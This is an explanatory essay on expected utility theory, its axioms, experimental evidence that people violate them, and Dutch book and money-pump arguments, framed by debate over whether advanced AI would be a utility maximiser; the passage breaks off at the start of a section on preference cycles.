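# Humans, Dutch books and utility: whether AI would maximise utility by design or by patches

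## What maximising expected utility means

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The agent assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. For each option, it averages the numbers of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, and it chooses the option with the highest average. Philosophers treat the theory as a standard of rationality, economists use it to model behaviour, and many writers on advanced AI assume that a capable enough machine would fit it.

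People do not maximise expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes. Their preferences contain inconsistencies, and a trader who knew of these could in principle offer a series of swaps that each seem attractive but together are certain to leave the person poorer. In practice, most people notice after a round or two that they are paying without gaining anything, and they refuse the next offer without resolving the inconsistencies.

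An artificial agent might get by in the same way, or it might have a utility function at its core. Sune, in *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as…*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, asked why anyone expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a utility maximiser when humans, who are among the most intelligent things known, are not. One reply was that agents like humans can notice the fault and try to repair themselves, though humans do it badly because they have no access to their own source code. In *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only*, chaosmage (2017) had already raised the possibility that utility functions suit only systems with a narrow task. Much of the disagreement is about what it means to "have" a utility function, and knowing what the theory requires of an agent helps explain why.

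### Utilities and lotteries

A utility function, u, assigns a number to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order record that ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Such numbers are no use for decisions under risk, because their averages depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 from an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking the same, but the second gamble then averages 5 and beats the first.

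Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to set the distances between outcomes on a utility scale. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for sure and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 0.75.

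The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the utilities of its outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, weighted by their probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The traveller now chooses between two raffle tickets. Ticket L gives an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. Ticket M gives an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam.

EU(L) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

EU(M) = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6

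An expected utility maximiser takes M, even though M cannot win her the holiday she wants most.

Utility is different from money. Suppose a woman refuses to stake her entire savings of $1,000 on a 20% chance of $10,000, a gamble that pays $2,000 on average. She may still be maximising expected utility, provided that u($1,000) is greater than 0.2 × u($10,000) + 0.8 × u($0). That is easy to believe if she has nothing else to live on. Utility also doesn't have to be selfish, since an outcome can include whatever the agent cares about, such as the welfare of strangers.

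### The four axioms

It is not obvious that a sensible agent should average utilities, since it might, for example, look only at the worst case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and asked which conditions on them are equivalent to maximising expected utility. Below, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. The letters can stand for outcomes or lotteries, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

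*Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two options: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu, ties included, has complete preferences over the menu. Options of different kinds are harder to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone who cannot rank these, and who does not think them equally good either, has incomplete preferences. For economists who equate preference with choice, completeness follows automatically, since a person who must choose will end up with one option or the other. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and a person may not have formed a judgement about every pair.

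*Transitivity* means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject written with AI in mind, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No three numbers can represent this preference cycle, because the number for onions would have to be higher than itself.

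*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Let A be finding $10, B an ordinary day and C death. Many people insist they would not accept any chance of death for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though doing so carries a small risk of death. An agent that really would refuse any such risk, however small, violates the axiom, as does one that regards some outcome as infinitely valuable.

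Under the remaining axiom, *independence*, whatever two lotteries have in common doesn't affect which one an agent prefers. For any C, and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. For example, a woman who prefers curry to pasta might order from a restaurant that fails to deliver on three nights in ten, leaving her with toast. The toast is equally likely whichever dish she orders, so it gives her no reason to switch to pasta. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and see nothing wrong with what they have done, even though the principle sounds harmless in the curry example.

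The last two assumptions are technical. The agent must have preferences over every lottery that can be made by mixing other lotteries, and it must treat a lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds of each final prize.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Given a finite set of outcomes, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries L and M,

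L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Philosophers call this kind of result a representation theorem. The utility function is easy to construct. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, and the best gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Continuity guarantees that for each outcome in between, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. Independence means that replacing an outcome in a lottery with a gamble the agent likes equally well does not change how the agent ranks the lottery. Replacing every outcome in this way turns each lottery into a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance of the best.

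In the raffle, the traveller values Bangkok as much as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so ticket M, with its 80% chance of Bangkok, is worth a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance of Cardiff to her. Ticket L gives her a 50% chance of Cardiff. These match the expected utilities from before because, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected utility of a lottery is the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in exchange for it.

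The scale need not run from 0 to 1. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4. The new function is 4u + 1; the tickets now score 3 and 3.4, and M still scores higher. In general, any function au + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in the size of the degree and the position of zero. An agent's utility therefore has no absolute level, and two people's utilities have no common unit. Two travellers could share every preference about the three cities, even if the range runs from misery to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

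Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a raffle. In 1954, Leonard Savage started instead from preferences among acts whose results depend on the unknown state of the world. He showed that if these preferences satisfy a richer set of axioms, they yield both a utility function and a unique set of subjective probabilities, which represent the agent's degrees of belief.

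### Sure losses and patches

The usual argument against breaking an axiom is that an agent that does so can be led to lose money, or something else it values, however uncertain events turn out. This is called a sure loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had not traded. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), three contract swaps cost a professor $60 in bribes and return him to his original job offer. Gustafsson requires that the victim know in advance what trades are coming, because losing to a trader who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

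A patch is a rule or habit that blocks a particular sure loss without fixing the preferences or probabilities behind it. For example, a professor might resolve never to pay for a contract he has already given up, but his preferences among the contracts may still be circular.

### As-if maximisers and built-in utility functions

The theorem describes the pattern of an agent's preferences but doesn't specify what produces it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, takes a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and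 knows how to do it, but he still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe his desires. Perhaps no mind could be so disconnected from its behaviour, but that is a further claim about psychology, which the four axioms don't imply.

Arbital gives the more ordinary example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, his decisions fit some consistent price per life, leaving aside options too expensive for his remaining budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. Any price between those figures then fits his decisions. He need not have a price in mind. He may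 find the idea of pricing a life repugnant, and simply rearrange the spending until he can see no way to save more lives.

Robert is an as-if maximiser, an agent whose choices fit some utility function, however it makes them. Many decision theorists have required nothing more for an agent to count as maximising utility. *Decision Theory*, an entry on encyclopedia.com, describes expected utility as a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, and says that a rational person need not use it as a procedure or even have the concept. Other theorists hold that utilities correspond to something real, such as strength of desire.

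A built-in utility function is one that the agent represents internally and uses to make choices. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes AIXI as a planner wrapped around a fixed utility function, which could be replaced without changing the planner. *Why does AGI need a utility function*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the remark that a utility function can be a real, separable part of a system but that such systems are exceptional.

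Neither property guarantees the other. Robert's choices fit a price that he never represents. A navigation program that scores routes by travel time does represent something like a utility function. But if it runs out of time after examining only a few routes, and examines different ones on each run, its choices may not fit any single ranking of the routes. The difference matters for AI systems because an engineer could hope to find a built-in function by looking inside the system, and perhaps to change it, whereas a function that merely fits the system's choices might not correspond to any component.

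An agent also qualifies too easily as an as-if maximiser if outcomes can be described in any way one likes. The pizza eater's cycle disappears if "pineapple when the alternative was mushrooms" and "pineapple when the alternative was onions" count as two separate outcomes, and the other toppings are treated the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two reactions. Some theorists restrict which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, so that the axioms still constrain the agent's preferences. Others accept that the theory can accommodate any behaviour and use it to organise a description of what an agent believes and wants. On the second view, calling an agent an as-if maximiser predicts nothing until the outcomes are specified.

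Once outcomes are defined as toppings alone, a patched agent can fall outside both categories. Suppose the pizza eater adopts the rule of never paying for a topping she has already traded away. The rule protects her money, but her choices between pairs of toppings are still circular, so no utility function fits them, whether she uses it herself or an observer infers it from her choices.

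## How human choices break the axioms

Researchers have tested the axioms since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. One inconsistent pair of choices is weak evidence of a violation, because anyone can misread a question or change their mind. The evidence is stronger when most of the inconsistencies go in the same direction, or when the same person repeats them on the same questions. Most studies test independence or transitivity. Completeness is harder to test because most experiments force an answer, and continuity is harder still because it applies to arbitrarily small probabilities.

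### Independence and the Allais paradox

Allais's 1953 thought experiment has two questions. In the first, option A is 100 million francs for certain, and option B is a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C is an 11% chance of 100 million, and option D is a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people choose A and then D. They don't want to risk a certain fortune, but 10% and 11% feel about the same, so they take the larger prize.

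It is easier to see what is wrong if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize (in millions of francs):

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each question, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so under independence they should not affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D, so someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

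No utility function fits the choice of A and D. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.1u(500) + 0.9u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

This contradicts the earlier result, whatever numbers we put in. Risk aversion doesn't remove the contradiction, because u can already represent any degree of it. Choosing B and C also breaks the axiom, but fewer people do that in Allais's version.

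*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) collects data from 81 experiments in 29 studies. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 version, one of the 81, had a top prize of 2,500 Israeli pounds and a middle prize of 2,400. Of 75 people, 59% made Allais's pair of choices, 41% were consistent with expected utility and nobody made the opposite pair. When John Conlisk put the original question to 236 people in 1989, with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, 44% made Allais's choices and 7% made the opposite ones.

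The prizes in both experiments were imaginary. With small sums, the pattern can almost vanish. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller in which only 4 of 79 people broke the axiom in either direction when the small prizes were hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when they were real. Fewer people also break the axiom when the experimenter presents the gamble in stages instead of as a list of probabilities. Allais built B from A by moving 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten of them to the top prize and one to nothing. In several experiments that split the moved probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, the pattern reversed, and more people chose B and C than A and D. These results support Blavatskyy and colleagues' description of the paradox as fragile. Many people break independence when the stakes are huge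 and the probabilities are arranged as Allais arranged them, but they don't break it the same way in every choice.

### Noise and the common ratio effect

Allais also devised a simpler test, the common ratio test. Suppose a person chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. An expected utility maximiser who takes the certain $30 must also take the 25% chance of $30, because dividing both sides of an inequality by four does not reverse it. People tend to take the certain $30 in the first choice but the 20% chance of $40 in the second, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

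*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025) re-examined 143 versions of this test, with 14,909 observations, and found that this effect also depends on the design. The results leaned towards the effect in 78% of the versions, but some of that could come from people who maximise expected utility and sometimes make mistakes.

For example, imagine a group of expected utility maximisers who all prefer the $30, but whose choices are all subject to random error of the same size. Suppose they take the $30 in the first question 80% of the time. In the second question, the difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large, so error changes their choice more often. If the error follows a normal distribution, they take the chance of $30 only 58% of the time. If the errors are also independent, about 33% of the group would show the common ratio effect and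 12% the opposite, although everyone's underlying preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to get around this by asking people to name amounts of money instead of making choices. People named the certain sum that would be as good as an 80% chance of $40, and the prize that, at a 25% chance, would be as good as a 20% chance of $40. An expected utility maximiser gives the same figure both times. Among 900 people online, the team found no systematic common ratio preference.

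Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that errors distort valuations too. They suggest using choices again, but asking only which option people pick more than half the time. The imaginary group above passes this test, since both 80% and 58% are over half. By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier studies still show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference partly to the probabilities and prizes used, because earlier researchers had mostly worked in a narrow range where the effect is strong.

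McGranaghan's team has since partly reversed its position. In an abstract for a Caltech seminar, they described small but significant common ratio preferences, and a systematic preference in the reverse direction on questions like Allais's original pair. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility fits the observed patterns. So the disagreement is now mostly about where independence fails and in which direction.

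### Cycles, or people changing their minds?

Tversky's 1969 experiment is the classic test of transitivity. He used five gambles, each with a single prize, which fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He drew the chances as shaded sectors of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. A person comparing neighbours might ignore the small difference in probability and take the larger prize each time. But when she compares the two ends of the range, the difference in probability is obvious, and she takes the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one, which completes a preference cycle. Tversky picked eight students out of 18 because they seemed prone to this, gave them each pair 20 times, and reported cycles in the direction he had predicted.

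People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it at least half the time. Under this rule, someone who never has a circular preference can still appear to have one. Suppose a man ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z on a third of occasions, Y, Z, X on another third and Z, X, Y on the rest. He then chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. His majority choices form a cycle, even though each of his rankings is transitive.

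Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made this objection in 2011 and proposed a different test. If a person's ranking may vary but is always transitive, and they follow it without error, the three probabilities in the cycle can add up to at most 2, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices. They reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with varying transitive preferences.

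*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) uses invented cases to show that their test can also give the wrong result. Suppose someone always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but errs 10% of the time when choosing between X and Y or between Y and Z, and 30% of the time between X and Z. The probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. They add up to 2.1, which is over the limit of 2, so this person fails the test despite having transitive preferences. Someone else might have one circular preference a third of the time, the opposite circular preference another third, and a transitive ranking otherwise. This person's probabilities add up to well under 2, so they pass. Percentages for separate pairs don't show whether someone's preferences are transitive, and later researchers have looked at whole patterns of answers or at how long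 people take to choose.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles that they expected to produce cycles. In one of their sets, each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

| Gamble | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 | 11.00 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 | 10.00 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 |

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y two times in three, Y pays more than gamble Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

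A hundred students at the University of Warwick made choices from eleven such sets, twice, with one question drawn at random and played for real money. With the gambles above, 59 of them cycled the first time and 60 the second. Most of those who cycled went the opposite way from the one just described, taking the certain £10 over X, Z over the certain £10, and X over Z. If people's rankings varied but were always transitive, with one drawn afresh for each choice, cycles could occur in at most 8 out of 27 cases, or about 30%. For some people the cycling was also more than a one-off slip, since 34 of the 100 cycled both times.

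However, this was the most extreme set. Leaving out a control set, on which only 6% of people cycled, the average was 26.5%, below the 30% limit. Repeated answers provide stronger evidence on these other sets. Across the ten sets, people gave the same three answers in both rounds 366 times out of 1,000, and 117 of those repeated patterns were cycles.

Birnbaum retested four of the sets on 22 students, giving each choice 60 times over 30 short sessions. He assumed that a person's preferences stay fixed within a session but may change between sessions. If someone answered the same question in two ways within a session, he treated one of the answers as an error. An error rate of 10%, for example, makes two answers disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so he could estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate. After allowing for errors, he found significant evidence of cycles in seven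 of the 22 students. One student had circular preferences an estimated 95% of the time. Another began with mostly transitive answers and ended with eight sessions of perfectly repeated cycles, yet passed Regenwetter's test on all four sets.

The retest confirms that some people have stable cycles, but not how common they are. For 20 of the 22 students, the most frequent pattern was transitive. On the gambles in the table, Birnbaum puts the cycle that most of the Warwick students showed at 51% in the original data and 2% in his own. The reason for the gap isn't clear, but differences in attention could account for some of it. Birnbaum's students answered 780 questions in under two hours, mostly without being paid for their choices, and five of them regularly picked gambles that were worse in every respect than the alternative.

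*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish real cycles from noise. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so choices that go against a person's real preference should tend to be slow. The method infers that someone prefers X to Y only if, for every time limit, she chooses X at least as often as Y within that limit. One participant, faced with gambles much like Tversky's, chose the first over the second 65% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the third over the first 60% of the time. His response times met the condition for all three pairs, so the paper counts this as a real cycle. Another participant had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but one pair did not meet the condition, so his apparent cycle might be noise.

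They applied the method to two existing datasets, one with 60 people who each made 960 choices and one with 30 people who each made 200. Among the loops of gambles where the method could determine every preference, an average of 19% per person were cycles in the first dataset and 14% in the second. The researchers regard this as conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences. It rules out a very wide range of explanations based on noise, provided that stronger preferences produce faster choices. But a quick and regular cycle could still come from a rule of thumb that the person would give up on reflection. The original experimenters also picked the gambles in order to find cycles, so the percentages don't measure how often people cycle in ordinary life.

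### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversal shows up when people both choose between two bets and put a price on each. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported it in 1971. They paired a "P bet", which offers a high probability of a modest prize, with a "$ bet", which offers a lower probability of a larger one. One pair looks like this:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average |
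|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | $4 with probability 35/36 | $1 with probability 1/36 | $3.86 |
| $ bet | $16 with probability 11/36 | $1.50 with probability 25/36 | $3.85 |

Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet. She then says that if she owned the bets, the lowest prices at which she would sell them are $3.80 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. If she is honest about these prices, she is indifferent between the $ bet and $5, prefers $5 to $3.80, and is indifferent between $3.80 and the P bet. By transitivity she should prefer the $ bet to the P bet, but she chose the P bet.

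In Lichtenstein and Slovic's study, 127 of the 173 students reversed at every opportunity, pricing the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that such results were irrelevant to economics, and expected that proper incentives might remove them. But people who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time when the bets were hypothetical and 70% of the time when they were for real money. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer, so random error alone doesn't explain the result.

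It is less clear which axiom the reversals break. To get people to state their true price for a bet, experimenters usually draw a random offer and let the person sell if the offer is at least her stated price. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that this gives people a reason to state their true price only if they satisfy independence. A person with transitive preferences who breaks independence could therefore appear to reverse. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman supported a simpler explanation in 1990, that people asked for a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust far enough for the chance of losing, so they overprice the $ bet.

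In Butler and Pogrebna's control set, students chose among a P bet, a $ bet and a certain £7, and never stated a price. Just 6% of the patterns were cycles. If most reversals came from circular preferences among bets and sums of money, we would expect more cycles here, although a cycle would only show up if £7 lay between a person's two prices. This suggests that pricing itself causes many of the reversals. Somebody who overprices bets may have quite orderly preferences when she chooses between them, but a trader who can switch between asking for prices and offering swaps could still take advantage of her.

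### When people would rather not choose

An experiment that forces people to pick an option can't show that they have incomplete preferences, because an arbitrary pick looks the same as a real preference. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, and always let them answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one of the 75 decisions for payment. Anyone who had put off that decision had to make it then, and lost 50 pence or cents from the prize.

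People rarely took this option, deferring in only 486 of about 23,000 decisions (2%). In each of the five rounds, though, 15% or 16% of the participants deferred at least once, and the proportion didn't fall with practice. Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, where someone has not yet worked out how to rank two options, from assertive incompleteness, where they hold that the options can't be ranked. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the steady rate of deferral indicates the assertive kind.

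The pattern of deferrals gives some support to a plainer explanation. One menu offered a choice between these lotteries, with prizes in pounds or euros:

- a 30% chance of 10, a 45% chance of 20, and otherwise nothing
- a 40% chance of 9, a 35% chance of 24, and otherwise nothing

Participants deferred on this menu 59 times. Another menu offered the same two lotteries with every chance of winning cut in half, and there they deferred 192 times. For anyone who satisfies independence, the two menus pose the same problem, so participants who deferred because they couldn't rank the lotteries should have done so equally often on both. The second menu had more awkward probabilities, such as 17.5%, and half the expected winnings. Many participants probably decided that comparing the lotteries wasn't worth the effort, and the authors acknowledge that it may not have been.

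The options in this experiment are also easier to compare than literacy and lifespan, or two careers, because all the outcomes are amounts of money and everyone prefers more of it. Incomplete preferences may be much more common where the options differ in kind, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Preferences or mistakes

A person who breaks an axiom by mistake may still have a utility function that she would follow if she could think more clearly. But if the violation expresses what she really wants, there is no such function. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, people give small probabilities too much weight. This would help explain the answers to Allais's first question, where a 1% chance of getting nothing puts people off option B. But the theory leaves open whether the extra weight reflects an attitude to risk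 or bad arithmetic.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked participants to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. This mirror is worth exactly $2.50, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Yet participants valued lotteries and mirrors almost identically, and those who misvalued the mirrors most tended to show the same biases with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something complicated.

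Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, blame the result on a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and these people chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the other quarter, the biases in the mirror tasks seemed to disappear when the critics took the median valuation. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the biases remain in the same people's average valuation, and that the median is a poor summary of these data. Both findings can be true if some careful participants misvalue the mirrors and many others don't. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea adds that he never meant to replace prospect theory with "complexity", and that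 researchers have long been unsure what the theory describes.

Oprea's experiments concern valuations, so they are only indirect evidence about the Allais paradox and cycles. Other evidence is mixed. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants became more consistent over the experiment without any feedback. Those who answered the same question differently in the first and last rounds mostly said afterwards that they preferred their later choice, which suggests they were correcting mistakes. But Butler and Pogrebna found that the half of their students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, against 4.6 for the rest. If cycles were mainly mistakes, the steadier students should have had fewer. Some violations are probably errors and others are stable features of how a person compares options, and the mix varies from one task to another.

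### How common the violations are

Most of the percentages so far come from questions that researchers designed to catch people out. Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment gives a better idea of how the same people do on several axioms with less extreme gambles. These are the figures for the first and last times that the participants saw the 15 menus:

| Share of participants who… | First round | Last round |
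|---|---|---|
| broke transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| broke independence | 32% | 25% |
| deferred at least once | 16% | 15% |
| fitted expected utility on every menu | 24% | 40% |

The rows are not directly comparable, since five sets of menus tested transitivity and only one pair tested independence. Most people failed to maximise expected utility in a single round of 15 decisions. Only 53 of the 308 people (17%) maximised it across all 75 decisions, even when a changed answer was treated as a sign of indifference. But nobody who broke transitivity over the whole experiment always chose one lottery over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first.

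The most common violation is that people often change their answer when asked the same question again. The students in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment repeated their choice between two gambles only 68% of the time. Of the violations with a consistent direction, preference reversal is the best established, since it persisted when sceptics tried to eliminate it by using real money. The Allais pattern is also well established for very large imaginary prizes, but researchers disagree about how far it extends to other prizes. There is now good evidence that some people have lasting preference cycles. Estimates of how many range from a small minority to more than half, depending on the gambles and the method, and nobody has a reliable figure for choices outside the laboratory. The evidence for incomplete preferences is the weakest, because most experiments give people no way to express them.

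## How a broken axiom becomes a sure loss

An inconsistency causes a loss only if someone arranges a set of offers so that the agent's own preferences lead it to pay and get nothing in return. Philosophers have worked out such arrangements for inconsistent probabilities, for preference cycles and for Allais's choices. The three arrangements below all work on an agent that judges each offer on its own merits.

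### Two tickets on the rain

Suppose a woman thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.6, and that the probability of no rain is also 0.6. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20, and exactly one of them will pay:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the rain ticket | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
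| Gain on the no-rain ticket | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the weather. If she had given each event a probability of 0.4, he would have bought the tickets from her instead. She would have received 80 cents and owed him $1.

Her probabilities break the axioms of probability. No event can have a probability below 0, an event that is certain has a probability of 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Since it must either rain or not, her probabilities for rain and no rain should add up to 1.

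A bookmaker can exploit other breaches of the addition rule in the same way. Suppose a fan gives his team a 0.3 chance of winning, a 0.3 chance of drawing and a 0.5 chance of avoiding defeat. The bookmaker sells him a $1 ticket on a win and another on a draw, for 60 cents in all, and buys from him a $1 ticket on avoiding defeat for 50 cents. If the team wins or draws, the fan collects $1 and owes $1. If it loses, none of the tickets pays. Either way, he has paid 60 cents and received 50, so he loses 10 cents.

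In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that following these rules is both necessary and sufficient to avoid a Dutch book. He imagined someone who names a price for a $1 ticket on each event and must then buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. Whether someone takes a single bet might depend only on how much they like risk, but de Finetti argued that this doesn't matter when they have to take either side. He called a person coherent if no combination of bets at their prices guarantees them a loss. In *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, Maggis (2023) states the theorem in modern form, with prices being coherent if and only if they obey the three rules.

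To prove that coherent prices must obey the rules, it is enough to give a recipe for a Dutch book against each kind of breach, as with the rain and the football. The proof in the other direction uses averages. Suppose the woman changes her probabilities to 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and buys three rain tickets and one no-rain ticket for $2.20. She gains 80 cents if it rains and loses $1.20 if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, her average gain is

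0.6 × $0.80 − 0.4 × $1.20 = 0.

Each ticket has an average gain of zero at her own price, so any combination she could buy or sell does too. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain, so no such combination exists.

A person can be coherent and still forecast badly. Someone who gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 every day, and no rain 0.01, is coherent. She will lose a great deal of money if she bets at those odds, but no set of such bets guarantees a loss whatever the weather.

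Economists know a close relative of this result as the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which connects the absence of riskless profits in a market to the existence of probabilities that make every price fair. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats the two as one theorem that can be read as a statement about either beliefs or prices. Maggis points out that the usual condition in finance is stricter than de Finetti's. Suppose a man gives snow a probability of 0 and so will give away tickets that pay out if it snows. Anyone who takes one might gain and can't lose, which a trader would call an arbitrage opportunity. But it isn't a Dutch book, because the man breaks even if it doesn't snow.

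### Once round a preference cycle

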